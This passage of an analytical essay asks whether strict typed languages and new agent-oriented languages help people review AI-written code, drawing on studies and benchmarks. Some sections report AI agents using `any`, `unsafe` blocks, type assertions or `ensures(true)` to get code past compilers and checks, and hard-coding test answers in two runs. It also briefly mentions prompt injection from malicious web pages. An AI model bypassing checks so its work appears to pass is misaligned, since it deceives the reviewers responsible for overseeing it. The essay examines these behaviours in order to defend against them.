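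Google can also point out that the gap in revisions between Rust and C++ has persisted since 2023, and that Rust's rollback rate has kept falling as its use has grown. If Rust's advantage came from early enthusiasts, it should have faded as more ordinary users took up the language. I find no equally simple way to explain this trend away, though Rust code could still be concentrated in the easier parts of the system.

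The review-time gap changed most between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep speculates that this was because the Android team had become better at Rust. If so, a team new to Rust may save little time at first. Android's move was gradual. Rust made up very little of Google's new Android code until 2023, and most of the old C++ is still there. Google has also had to train its developers, and is adding a course module on unsafe code. The post doesn't estimate the cost of any of this. Google evidently thinks the switch is worthwhile, because it keeps extending Rust to new places. For example, Google (2026) describes adding a Rust component to the Pixel 10 phone's modem software to read replies from the internet's address-lookup system.

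A more serious problem for oversight is that time in review doesn't measure how much attention a change gets. A change can wait for days while nobody looks at it. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (2026) measured review durations in open-source projects that use Gerrit. The median for medium-sized changes was about a day in one group of projects and more than a week in another. A week is far longer than anyone would spend reading a change of that size. The averages were several times higher than the medians because some changes stay open for months. Google's chart also shows averages, so fewer stuck changes could account for much of the 25%. The number of revisions is probably a better measure of attention, since someone usually has to look again after each one.

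The comparison is also only with C++. Vander Stoep leaves out Java and Kotlin because they are used for different work in Android. Java, Python and TypeScript manage memory automatically, so reviewers of code in those languages already have little reason to look for memory corruption. A company that writes web services in TypeScript can't expect the same benefit from Rust, although it might gain from Rust's other checks.

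People wrote most of the code behind these figures, at least in the earlier years. *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) reports that AI generated 50% of Google's new code in autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026. Those shares are for the whole company, and Google's comparison doesn't separate AI-written changes from the rest.

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to help rewrite giflib, a small C library for GIF images, in Rust. The library has about 3,000 lines, according to 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, and people had to correct the model's handling of pointer ownership, lifetimes and the boundary with C code. Google ran the new version on more than 30 million real GIF files to check that it behaved like the old one. The Rust compiler could not have established that. Further automated testing exposed an out-of-bounds write in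 the original C code. By the time outside researchers reported it as a vulnerability, Google's production systems were already running the Rust version.

An agent can also get difficult code past the compiler by putting it in unsafe blocks, which is a concern for larger AI-made ports such as that of the JavaScript toolkit Bun (2026). If agents use these blocks freely, the `unsafe` keyword becomes much less useful for locating risk.

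### What a 25% saving does to a doubled load

Suppose a team's reviewers face twice as many changes each, as at the company that doubled its output, and a new language cuts the time per change by 25%. The load on each reviewer is then

2 × 0.75 = 1.5 times the old level.

Review time per change would have to fall by 50% to keep the load level. Multiplying in the 20% reduction in revisions would count much of the saving in review time twice, because fewer revisions are presumably part of why review is shorter.

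This calculation favors Rust. It uses elapsed time as a measure of attention, and it assumes that every change moves from C++ to Rust, that changes stay the same size, and that AI-written changes benefit as much as human-written ones. If only half the changes move to Rust, the load is 1.75 times the old level. If all move but each takes 20% longer because an AI wrote it (roughly the difference that He and colleagues found), the load is 1.8 times the old level. The saving could be larger, though, for a team whose reviewers spend most of their time looking for memory errors.

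Switching languages also gives this saving only once, while the volume of code may keep growing. If changes per reviewer double every 14 months, as roughly happened at that company, a 25% saving offsets about six months of growth.

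## Experiments comparing strict and loose languages, with human and AI authors

An experiment can randomly assign the language each participant uses, whereas Google did not choose at random which Android changes to write in Rust. Researchers ran several such experiments with human programmers in the 2010s, mostly on static type checking, and others have since run similar tests with agents. Together, the results show reasonably well how strictness affects the author of code, but they show little about how it affects the reviewer.

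### Trials with human programmers

Stefan Hanenberg, a German computer scientist, led much of this work. In Hanenberg's *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type Systems* (2010), 49 participants spent about 27 hours writing a parser, a program that works out the structure of a text. They used a language built for the experiment, and only some had a version with static type checking. Overall, type checking made them neither faster nor slower.

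Later trials had people work on somebody else's code, which is closer to a reviewer's job. For *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Static Typing on Software Maintainability* (2014), Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues gave 33 participants maintenance tasks in Java, which has static type checking, and in Groovy, a closely related language where it is optional. Everyone worked in both languages, so the researchers could compare each person's performance in the two. Participants were faster in Java at using undocumented code and at fixing type errors. Types made no measurable difference when the error was semantic, meaning that the types fit but the program did the wrong thing, as with the missing 20% maximum in `lateFee`. The tasks avoided loops and recursion, which make completion times vary a lot, so the bugs were simpler than many that reviewers face.

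Part of the benefit seems to come from seeing type names, even if no compiler checks them. Spiza and Hanenberg tested this in *Type Names without Static Type Checking Already Improve the Usability of APIs* (2014), with 20 participants who had to use unfamiliar code. Type names in the source helped them, but a single wrong name made them slower than having no type names at all. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a reviewer shouldn't want an agent to write type names that nothing checks.

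In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) estimated how many real JavaScript bugs a type checker would have caught. They took 400 bugs that developers had fixed on GitHub, added types by hand to the faulty code, and ran TypeScript and Facebook's Flow on it. Each checker caught 15% of the bugs. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 11% and 19%.

This result is relevant to review because every bug in the sample had reached a public codebase, so it had survived the author's own checks and whatever review the project did. A type checker would have caught about one in seven of them. The researchers knew what each bug was when they added the types, which may have inflated that figure. On the other hand, the sample leaves out type errors that people had already caught by reading or testing.

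The largest study of human authors, *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub* (Ray, Posnett and colleagues, 2014), analysed 729 finished projects in 17 languages, with about 1.5 million commits. It predicted each project's number of bug-fixing commits from its language, adjusting for the project's size, age, number of developers and total commits. Eleven languages had a statistically significant association with bug-fixing commits, and stricter languages had modestly fewer of them.

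In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019), Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues reanalysed the original study's data and could confirm an association for only four of the eleven languages, with very small effects. Some commits appeared in the data more than once, and many files counted as TypeScript were translation files that also end in `.ts`. The keyword search for bug fixes was also unreliable, because a search for "fix" also matches "infix". Developers checked a sample by hand for the reanalysis and found that about a third of the supposed bug fixes were something else.

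The controlled trials are therefore the better evidence on human programmers, though they are small. They suggest that types save people some time in understanding unfamiliar code and remove a minority of bugs, but do little about type-correct code that behaves wrongly.

### What strictness costs an agent

Agents make these experiments much cheaper, because a researcher can give the same agent the same task twenty times. Endoh's *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* describes a March 2026 test in which Anthropic's coding agent wrote a small version of Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. The agent worked in 13 languages, and again in Python and Ruby with an added type checker. It wrote the program 20 times in each of these 15 setups, with one run for a basic version and another to extend it, for a total of 600 runs.

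Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the fastest and cheapest. Endoh's summary is that statically typed languages were 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive. The 2.6 is a ratio of times, for Ruby with a type checker, and the largest cost ratio is about 2.3. The most useful comparisons are between close relatives that differ mainly in type checking:

| Loose and strict version | Average cost | Average time | Final length |
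|---|---|---|---|
| Python, then with the checker mypy | $0.38, $0.57 | 75 s, 125 s | 235, 326 lines |
| Ruby, then with the checker Steep | $0.36, $0.84 | 73 s, 187 s | 219, 304 lines |
| JavaScript, then TypeScript | $0.39, $0.62 | 81 s, 133 s | 248, 310 lines |

Strictness isn't the only thing that affects cost. Perl, Lua and Scheme don't check types before a program runs, yet they cost $0.55 to $0.60, slightly more than Go, Java and Rust. Endoh, who helps develop Ruby and warns readers of that bias, suspects that the three cheapest languages also benefit from the amount of code written in them in the model's training data.

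The extra costs are small sums, although the ratios look large. Type-checked Python cost 19 cents more per program and type-checked Ruby 48 cents more. If a reviewer costs a company $100 an hour, those sums buy about seven and 17 seconds of the reviewer's time, so types would be worth the money if they saved slightly more reading than that. But the type-checked programs were also 39% longer, which might give the reviewer more to read. Endoh didn't measure whether types reduced or increased reading time. The waiting time matters more to someone who watches the agent work, which is the use Endoh has in mind.

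The programs were also small, at 216 to 517 lines, and the agent started from an empty folder. Endoh accepts that static typing may help in larger projects. The three failed runs, two in Rust and one in Haskell, are not evidence against strict languages. In one of the failed Rust runs, the agent complained that the tests were wrong, and it seems to have been right, because one test looked for the program in a folder that didn't contain it. Endoh took the complaint for a hallucination.

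Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, controlled more carefully for the difficulty of the task. They gave five models the same 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, a strict language that few companies use. They then counted output tokens, the fragments of text that models produce and vendors charge for. Their statistical model is

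log(tokens) = language + problem + noise

The problem term gives each problem its own baseline, so the language term measures differences between solutions to the same problem. Because the model uses logarithms, the language term can be converted to a ratio, where 1.30 means 30% more tokens than in Python.

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.85 (not significant) | 1.07 (not significant) | 1.44 |
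| Qwen 3.6 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

For the three open-weight models (the first three in the table), the typical finished OCaml program was about as long as the Java one, but the agents used more than twice as many tokens to get there, so longer programs don't explain most of the extra tokens. Gemma in particular struggled with OCaml's rules. Of its failed attempts, 92% didn't compile, and it often resubmitted code it had already tried. On one problem it got stuck 14 times before it identified the type error, and then the same algorithm passed every test.

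A shortage of training data probably explains much of this. One large public collection of training code has around 200 gigabytes each of Java and Python, 12 gigabytes of Rust, and even less OCaml. For GPT-5.5, though, using Java instead of Python raised the cost as much as using OCaml did, even though Java is much more common in training data. Stronger models may have mostly overcome the shortage, leaving a fairly uniform extra cost of about 30% for working in any language other than Python.

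This difference in token use also depends on how one counts. The ratios describe a typical problem, but a few hard problems use a large share of the tokens. If one divides all of Sonnet's tokens, including those from failed runs, by the number of problems it solved, Python uses the most tokens per solution, about 6,100, and Rust the fewest, about 4,500. That figure would matter more to a team paying for the tokens. Contest problems are also unlike most company work, and on larger programs, such as a complete decoder for a compressed file format, neither strict nor loose languages do consistently better.

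Cost is now a better objection to strict languages than the claim that AI agents can't write them. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) reports that agents built a working chess engine in every language tried, including COBOL, the proof language Lean 4, and CSS, which normally styles web pages.

### A weaker model in Python and TypeScript

Only one of these 2026 tests observed an agent doing ordinary company work. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, studied a codebase with a Python back end and a TypeScript front end at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. One developer used Claude Opus for 28 days and then GLM, a weaker model running on the company's own hardware, for another 28. The researchers measured the share of commits that fixed something.

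| Main language of the commit | Fixes with Claude Opus | Fixes with GLM |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 46 of 95 (48%) | 198 of 228 (87%) |
| TypeScript | 20 of 48 (42%) | 50 of 79 (63%) |

Fixes became more common in both languages, rising by 38 percentage points in Python and 22 in TypeScript. Peng and colleagues suggest that the TypeScript compiler showed the weaker model its mistakes while the model was still working, so fewer needed a separate fix. If so, strictness would be most valuable to teams that use cheaper models.

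The researchers say that the gap between the languages isn't statistically significant within either period. That is right for Opus. For GLM, a simple test on their counts gives a gap of 4.6 standard errors, which would be very unlikely by chance if the commits were independent. But they clearly weren't, since about 70% of the commits in the GLM period came in runs of three or more fixes, and the longest run had 58. A couple of troublesome features in the back end could have produced most of the gap.

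The case isn't really a comparison of typed with untyped code either, because the company also ran mypy on its Python. Back-end and front-end work can also go wrong in different ways, and the developer was the study's first author. The keyword search for fixes resembles the one that misled Ray and colleagues, since "patch" also matches "dispatch", but this matters less here because about 92% of the matches carried an explicit `fix:` label. The case justifies little more than running a proper experiment with weaker models.

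### Using the compiler while the agent writes

The simplest way to help an agent with a strict language is to let it run the compiler, correct its code and try again. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) tested this loop on 699 small C tasks with 16 models, allowing up to five attempts. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model. The gain did not consistently rise or fall with model size, which counts a little against the idea that weak models benefit most. The researchers checked whether programs compiled and resembled a reference solution, but not whether they worked.

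In this loop the compiler sees the code only once it is finished, and by then the model may have built a lot on top of an early mistake. Type-constrained generation steps in sooner. Suppose a model has written this much of a function that should return the year of a date such as "2026-12-05":

```typescript
function yearDue(date: string): number {
  const year = date.slice(0, 4);
  return year
```

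A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one. Type-constrained generation checks each pick. If no continuation could turn the code into a program with correct types, the system sets that token's probability to zero and picks again. For example, if the variable `year` holds text but the function has to return a number, the check would rule out a semicolon after `year`, because the function would then return text, but would allow `.length`, because the length of a text is a number.

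To decide this, the checker tracks every declared name and its type, then searches for a chain of operations that leads from the current type to the required type. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built such a checker for a large part of TypeScript in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*. They found that 94% of the compilation errors in their models' code were type errors and 6% were syntax errors, so a checker that checks only syntax would miss nearly all of them.

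Their method cut compilation errors by more than half. The number of programs that worked rose by 3.5% to 5.5% when the models wrote new code or translated existing code, and by 37% when they had to repair code that didn't compile. The `yearDue` example shows why the gain for new and translated code might be small. If the model continues with `.length`, the function compiles and returns 4 for every date. The model also gets no explanation when the method rejects a token, and it can't go back and change what it has already written. An ordinary compiler error would have given it the chance to write `return Number(year)` instead.

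Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, combine the early check with an explanation. Their system works with Rust, and with commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden. Take a variant of the earlier Rust example, in which a program refers to an item in a list and then makes the list longer:

```rust
fn describe(v: &mut Vec<i32>) -> String {
    let third = &v[2];
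    v.push(4);
    let text = third.
```

The mistake becomes unavoidable at the final dot. Before it, `third` could still have been the start of a longer name that the file defines later. The system now turns the fragment into a complete program:

```rust
fn describe(v: &mut Vec<i32>) -> String {
    let third = &v[2];
    v.push(4);
    &third;
    placeholder()
}
```

The placeholder can stand for a value of any type, so it causes no errors of its own. The ordinary Rust compiler then rejects the program because `third` is still in use after the list has changed. The system matches the error message to the model's unfinished code, and the model starts again, this time with the explanation. The system reported errors a median of three lines after their source, compared with 89 lines when checking waited for the finished file.

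Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested feedback during writing with seven models on two deliberately difficult tasks, translating C libraries into Rust and using library functions that had recently changed. Without any feedback, 65.9% of the outputs failed to compile. Ordinary compiler feedback reduced this to 20.7%, and feedback during writing reduced it to 13.1%. Feedback during writing was also faster than ordinary feedback, adding an average of 135 seconds per task instead of 233, compared with no feedback.

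This makes a strict language less work for the agent, which weakens the objection that strictness takes too much work. It helps the reviewer less, because CI should already stop code that doesn't compile before anyone reads it. The reviewer cares about how much of the compiling code is wrong. When Claude Opus 4.8 translated C libraries, feedback during writing raised the share of outputs that compiled from 92.5% to 97.4%, but the share that passed the tests only from 61.0% to 62.3%. With feedback, about 35% of its outputs compiled but failed the tests. Some weaker models gained more. Kimi K2.7, for example, went from passing 40% of the translation tasks to 54%.

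### How often agents switch the checks off

An agent can also get past a compiler by using an escape hatch, as the agent that wrote `lateFee` did with `any`. That would count as a success in most of these experiments, since the program compiles and passes its tests. Even Endoh's type-checked Python allowed it, because mypy's strict mode accepts a value that the author explicitly labels `Any`.

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared AI agents with people in TypeScript projects. Agents were nine times as likely as people to use `any`, and they made more use of other constructs that bypass type checks. Maintainers still accepted the agents' pull requests 1.8 times as often as those from people. The maintainers may have noticed each `any` and judged it harmless, or the agents may have had easier tasks. But if agents commonly write `any` and reviewers commonly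 accept it, requiring code to pass type checks gives less assurance than it seems to.

Agents do not always take shortcuts. Wu and colleagues let their agents see all the tests, so the agents could easily have hard-coded the expected answers, but this happened in only two of 2,000 runs, both by GPT-5.5 on the same problem. However, agents may have little reason to cheat on contest problems, since they can usually solve them honestly. They have more reason to cheat when they face a tangled type error in a large old codebase.

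Teams can ban some escape hatches automatically. A standard TypeScript checking tool can reject every `any`, and a Rust project can forbid `unsafe` code in its own source. An agent may then look for a workaround, such as writing `as unknown as Invoice` in TypeScript, which tells the compiler to treat any value as an invoice. A ban therefore has to cover these assertions too, or at least flag each one for the reviewer. Escape hatches are also easy to count, so future language experiments should count them.

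### A trial that measures the reviewer

Apart from Google's review times, which don't come from an experiment, almost all the evidence here measures how fast authors work or how many mistakes they make. The Java and Groovy trial comes closest to testing how language affects reviewers, because its participants had to understand code they hadn't written. Singh and colleagues tested reviewers, but they varied the label on the code, not its language. Nobody appears to have published a trial that measured both the time people took and the mistakes they made when reviewing the same AI-written changes in a strict and a loose language.

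The results for authors don't show how strictness affects reviewers, because it could help an author and still hurt a reviewer. Types make the code longer, which gives the reviewer more to read. A reviewer who knows that the compiler has approved a change may also read it less carefully, and so miss a fault like the one in `lateFee` that no compiler would catch. But written-out types may make such faults easier to see, because they leave the reviewer less to work out.

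A trial could start with about 100 small tasks, each with a written rule such as the 20% maximum and a set of hidden tests. Reviewers would see the rule but not the tests. They would judge one of three versions of each change:

| Version | How to make it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | An agent writes TypeScript, with `any` and type assertions banned | The proposed improvement |
| Stripped | A tool deletes the types from the strict version | The same program and faults, without types to read |
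| Loose | The agent writes JavaScript from the start | Ordinary practice without type checking |

JavaScript and TypeScript are so similar that reviewers' familiarity with the language would hardly affect the result. Any difference between the strict and stripped versions would come from reviewers reading the types, while any difference between the stripped and loose versions would come from the agent having had to satisfy the compiler. Each reviewer would get a randomly chosen version and would never see the same task twice.

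The researchers would record minutes of active reading, how often reviewers approved a faulty change, and how often they rejected a sound one. The test would favor strictness if reviewers spent less time reading without approving more faulty changes. Payment should depend partly on correct verdicts, since reviewers on a flat fee per change would have a reason to hurry.

Suppose reviewers approve 40% of faulty changes in the loose version, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 30%. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of reviews of faulty changes needed for each version is

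n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7] ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

If half of the changes are faulty, three versions need about 2,100 reviews, which would cost about $53,000 at 15 minutes per review and $100 an hour. With that many faults, reviewers will probably be more alert than they are at work. One faulty change in five would be more realistic, but would raise the cost to about $132,000. The actual cost would be somewhat higher, because verdicts on the same change are not fully independent. Even so, a large software company would spend roughly as much as it does on one engineer in a year, and far less than it would on moving its code to another language.

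The trial's main weakness is that its reviewers would be unfamiliar with the code. People who know a codebase well may already remember most of its types, and would then gain less from seeing them written down. A company with a large JavaScript codebase could check this by running the same trial on its own past changes, with some reviewers from the team that owns the code and some from other teams.

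## New programming languages designed for AI authors and human reviewers

The languages in those experiments all date from when people typed the code. Since late 2025, some programmers have been designing languages for AI agents to write in. PulseAugur's *New catalog details 21 AI agent programming languages in 3 camps* reports on a community catalogue of them. Most are small projects, and nobody appears to have tested any of them on reviewers. Their designs still give a good idea of what a language could show a reviewer that Python or TypeScript can't.

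### Fewer keystrokes, less clarity

Type inference is Ronacher's main example of clarity that language designers gave up to save keystrokes. The compiler works out what type a variable has, so the programmer doesn't have to write it:

```typescript
const outstanding = account.invoices.filter(isOpen).map(toBalance);
```

The compiler can infer whether `outstanding` is a list of numbers, but a reviewer reading this line in a pull request has to look up `toBalance`, which may be in another file. A code editor can show the type using a background program called a language server, but agents often don't start one, and a reviewer reading a diff in a web browser may not have one. Adding `: number[]` would take a person ten keystrokes and an agent almost no effort. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, used to avoid explicit types because they slowed down experiments, but finds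 them much more attractive now that an agent can type them.

Most of Ronacher's other criteria serve local reasoning, which means understanding a piece of code from the few lines in front of you. An agent usually has a handful of files loaded and finds everything else by text search. A reviewer reading a diff is in much the same position, so both benefit from names that are easy to search for. In Go, code that uses the type `Context` from the package `context` nearly always has to refer to it as `context.Context`, which shows where it comes from. In JavaScript, a file can import a function under a new name, or from a file that only re-exports it, and a text search may then miss it. Ronacher would also cut back on macros, code that generates other code, because their main purpose was to save typing.

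Another criterion is a single command that checks everything and either passes or fails. In many projects, code can run on the agent's machine and then fail in CI because their setups differ slightly. Ronacher also wants a syntax that needs little reformatting, so that a small edit produces a small diff. Error handling is harder to fix. Agents tend to catch every error, log it and recover badly, which can hide failures from reviewers and users. Ronacher leans towards functions whose return type shows that they can fail, but admits that this makes functions awkward to combine.

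These criteria come from one programmer's work with agents. Ronacher suggests testing them by counting how many edits and attempts agents need for common tasks, which is much cheaper than a trial with reviewers. Ronacher advises language designers to "make sure the agent is happy and extend from there to the human". Designers who follow this advice will have plenty of data on agents and hardly any on reviewers, so they will probably favor agents where the needs of the two conflict.

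### A function that needs the clock and random numbers

The criterion that would help reviewers most is probably declared effects. Suppose a website gives each user who logs in a token, a piece of data that proves for a limited time who they are and what they may do. In a language like the one Ronacher sketches, the function that issues tokens might look like this:

```
fn issue_token(user: UserId, scopes: []Scope) -> Token
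    needs { time, rng }
{
    return Token{
        id: rng.bytes(16),
        user,
        scopes,
        expires: time.now().add(24h),
    }
}
```

A scope is a permission, such as permission to read files, and `rng` is a random number generator. From the header alone, a reviewer can see that the function takes a user and a list of permissions, returns a token, and needs the clock and random numbers. More importantly, if the compiler enforces the list of effects, the reviewer can see that the function can't store the token in a database, write it to a log file or send it over the network. A missing effect can also be suspicious. If the header listed only `time`, a reviewer would know that the function wasn't generating a random identifier for the token, and attackers can exploit tokens with predictable identifiers.

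The list is an upper limit on what the function does. In Ronacher's version, the header includes `rng`, but nothing in the body visibly uses it. Creating a token may use random numbers internally, or the marker may be unnecessary. Unnecessary markers do no direct harm, but they make the list less informative, so a compiler should ideally reject them.

Effects also spread to callers. If a `login` function calls `issue_token`, then `login` needs the clock and random numbers too. If an agent then adds a line to `issue_token` that sends usage statistics to an outside company, `net` is added to the header of `issue_token` and of every function that calls it, directly or indirectly. In TypeScript the same change would be one line in the middle of a function. A team could set CI to require a person's approval whenever a header gains an effect, and give less scrutiny to changes that leave the headers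 alone. However, functions near the top of a program collect almost every effect, so a reviewer learns very little from their headers.

Declared effects also make tests more reliable, because a test can replace each one:

```
test "a token lasts one day" {
    using time = time.fixed("2026-12-05T09:00:00Z");
    using rng = rng.deterministic(seed: 7);

    let token = issue_token(user("ana"), ["read"]);
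    assert(token.expires == date("2026-12-06T09:00:00Z"));
}
```

The clock is fixed and the generator produces the same numbers each time, so the test always gives the same result. `lateFee`, by contrast, reads the real clock inside its body, so an author testing it has to override the machine's clock or work out a due date relative to today. With a replaceable clock, the author could set the date to 22 June, use an invoice due on 1 June, and check that the fee is 20%. Ronacher finds that agents write many flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others, and that today's languages make such tests easy to write.

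The header can't show whether the logic is right. `issue_token` would have the same header if it made tokens last 24 years or gave every user an administrator's permissions. Ronacher's test checks only that the token expires in the future, so a 24-year token would pass. Effect names are also coarse, because `net` covers every address on the internet.

The reason for the 24-hour limit also has to be recorded somewhere. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) proposes a language that keeps prose, code and validation in the same file. A reviewer could then compare the rule with the line that implements it. But a compiler can't check ordinary prose, and an agent may have written both the explanation and the code.

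### Three working languages

Vera, Zero and NanoLang have working compilers and put some of these ideas into practice. Each has features for reviewers and features for agents.

| Language | Main help for the reviewer | Main help for the agent | State in 2026 | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | Effects and checked conditions in each header | No variable names to confuse; errors that include a fix | Version 0.0.127, draft specification | 50 problems, authors only |
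| Zero | Headers show which functions can reach the outside world | Structured errors; direct edits to the program's structure | Version 0.3.4, frequent breaking changes | One large trial port |
| NanoLang | A test with every function | Simple syntax; a reference file written for models | Version 3.3.7, mostly one author's project | Informal trials |

Alasdair Allan designed Vera for AI models to write. As Allan (2026), in *Vera*, explains, each function must declare its effects, what it requires of its inputs and what it ensures about its result. The part of `lateFee` that counts days might look like this:

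```
public fn days_late(@Int, @Int -> @Int)
  requires(@Int.0 >= @Int.1)
  ensures(@Int.result >= 0)
  effects(pure)
{
  @Int.0 - @Int.1
}
```

`pure` means the function has no effects. The compiler uses Z3, a program that proves logical statements automatically, to check the `requires` condition at each call and the `ensures` condition against the body. If an agent wrote the subtraction the wrong way round, the result could be negative and the compiler would reject the function. The compiler turns conditions that Z3 can't decide into runtime checks, so some mistakes surface only when the program runs.

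Vera has no variable names. `@Int.0` is the most recent whole number in scope and `@Int.1` is the one before it. `days_late` takes the due date first and then today's date, so `@Int.0` is today and `@Int.1` is the due date, but a reviewer couldn't tell that from the code. Allan's reason is that models often choose misleading names or lose track of what a name refers to. Removing names may well help the agent, but it deprives the reviewer of the words that explain what each value is for. It also conflicts with Ronacher's criterion of searchable names, because `@Int.0` would appear all over the program with different meanings.

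The first example in Vera's documentation is a function called `safe_divide`, which divides `@Int.0` by `@Int.1`. If `@Int.0` refers to the later argument, a call with 10 and 2 divides 2 by 10 and returns 0, where most reviewers would probably expect 5. The compiler verifies the function anyway, because the condition in its header has the two numbers in the same order. Vera has a command that lists which parameter each reference means, and reviewers would need it often.

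Requiring conditions doesn't guarantee that they are useful. In another of Allan's examples, a function fetches a web page and has an AI model summarise it. Its header contains `ensures(true)`, a condition that always holds. This is reasonable when nobody can predict the page's contents, but an agent could write `ensures(true)` on any function whose real condition is hard to prove, and so avoid the proof. Reviewers can at least find it with a text search.

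Zero comes from Vercel Labs, the experimental arm of a web-hosting company. According to InfoQ's *Vercel Labs Ships Zero* (2026), the compiler requires any function that interacts with the outside world to accept a value called `World`. A reviewer can therefore see which functions have no access to the network or files. Function headers are less informative than Ronacher's `needs` list if programmers pass the whole `World` value around, because a function that only prints text would then look the same as one that opens network connections.

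More radically, Zero's compiler reads a graph instead of text. The graph is a database of the program's functions, types and calls. Vercel Labs' *Zerolang* explains that an agent queries this graph and submits edits to it, and the system rejects edits that are invalid or based on an outdated version. These checks make editing safer for the agent, but reviewers read text that the compiler generates from the graph, so they approve a view of the program instead of the program itself. Zero has a command that checks whether the text and the graph match, and a team would need to run it in CI on every change. Otherwise a reviewer could approve harmless text while the graph contains something else.

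Zero's errors also come with stable codes and suggested repairs in a machine-readable format, mainly for the agent's benefit. Malte Ubl, Vercel's chief technology officer, has described an experiment in which a rewrite of Bun in Zero passed 98.7% of its tests after about 22 hours. That result is impressive for AI authors, but it doesn't show how hard the rewrite would be to review. Vercel Labs warns against using Zero with production systems or sensitive data.

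NanoLang, by the FreeBSD co-founder Jordan Hubbard, requires a test for every function. The compiler rejects a function without a `shadow` block, like this one for a $100 invoice, in cents, that is ten days overdue:

```
shadow late_fee {
    assert (== (late_fee 10000 10) 1000)
}
```

A reviewer gets an example of what each function does beside the function itself. But a `late_fee` function with no 20% maximum would pass this test, and the compiler would also accept `assert true` as a test. Hubbard has produced machine-checked proofs about the core of the language. These give reason to trust that the core behaves as its definition specifies, but they don't show that any program written in the language is correct.

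According to its documentation, Aver, a similar language, is designed to help AI generate code that people can inspect and constrain. It can record a run of a program, including its effects, and replay it exactly. That could help a reviewer see what a change does without working through every line.

### Code that runs before anyone could read it

Some AI-written code never reaches a reviewer. For example, an agent handling a customer's request may write a short program and run it seconds later. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends Scala, an established language with strict types, to check such code before it runs. The programmer leaves a gap in the program, with a description of the task and the type of result required. When the running program reaches the gap, a model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks that code as if a person had written it there, and sends any errors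 back to the model for another attempt.

LACUNA checks each piece of model-written code in full before running any of it. Suppose a model writes code that subtracts 50 from an account balance, then returns a sentence where the program needs a number. Many systems would subtract the 50 before the error appeared. LACUNA rejects the code before the balance changes.

An optional Scala feature also limits what the model's code can reach. If the gap is in a place where the program can read one file but has no network access, the model's code can read the file but can't send it anywhere, even if the model has read instructions to do so on a malicious web page. Code could still get around these limits by looking up other code by name while running or by starting a separate program, but a compiler setting called safe mode forbids both. With safe mode on, a person can review the permissions around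 each gap once instead of trying to review everything a model might write there. A permitted action can still be wrong, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

Agents solved fewer tasks through LACUNA than by calling the same tools in the usual way. On 392 simulated customer-service tasks, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% without it. Zhao and colleagues describe these results as on par, but that is hard to accept when the gap is 14 percentage points. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% without it. The type check may not be the cause, because the LACUNA agents had to write whole programs while the others made individual tool calls. On a separate set of research tasks, the compiler rejected 8.6% of what DeepSeek's model wrote, and there were 0.7 retries per question on average.

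### Writing a language that is missing from the training data

The most direct evidence on whether models can write an unfamiliar language comes from Allan (2026), in *VeraBench*. Six models solved 50 problems in Vera, Python and TypeScript. None had seen Vera in training, so they learned it from a reference document in the prompt. These are the shares of programs that gave the right output:

| Model | Python | TypeScript | Vera | Vera compared with Python |
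|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 86% | 91% | 100% | 14 points higher |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 96% | 91% | 5 points lower |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 88% | 79% | 83% | 5 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 96% | 88% | 8 points lower |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 83% | 78% | 15 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 88% | 79% | 17 points lower |

This is too little evidence for Allan's interpretation that a language's design matters more than the volume of training data. Five of the six models did better in Python than in Vera, and the averages are 86.5% for Vera, 88.8% for TypeScript and 92.5% for Python. Each model had only one run. Claude Sonnet 4 scored four points higher in Vera than in TypeScript in an earlier version of the test, but nine points lower in this one.

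The results do show that even these older models can write at least small programs in a language they have never seen. Willison (2026), in *jordanhubbard/nanolang*, reached a similar conclusion after asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write a fractal-drawing program in NanoLang. With only a reference file, the model wrote code that didn't compile. An agent that could also read the compiler's errors and the project's examples then got it working. Ronacher adds that training data isn't the only thing that matters, since agents know Apple's Swift language well but often struggle with the tools for building Swift apps.

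The results were more worrying for oversight on a harder version of VeraBench, where models had to write the conditions in the headers themselves from an English description. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91% to 50%, though Kimi K2.5's stayed at 100%. Reviewers who rely on those conditions need them to be right, and writing them seems to have been the hard part for some models.

### Missing libraries and unfamiliar code

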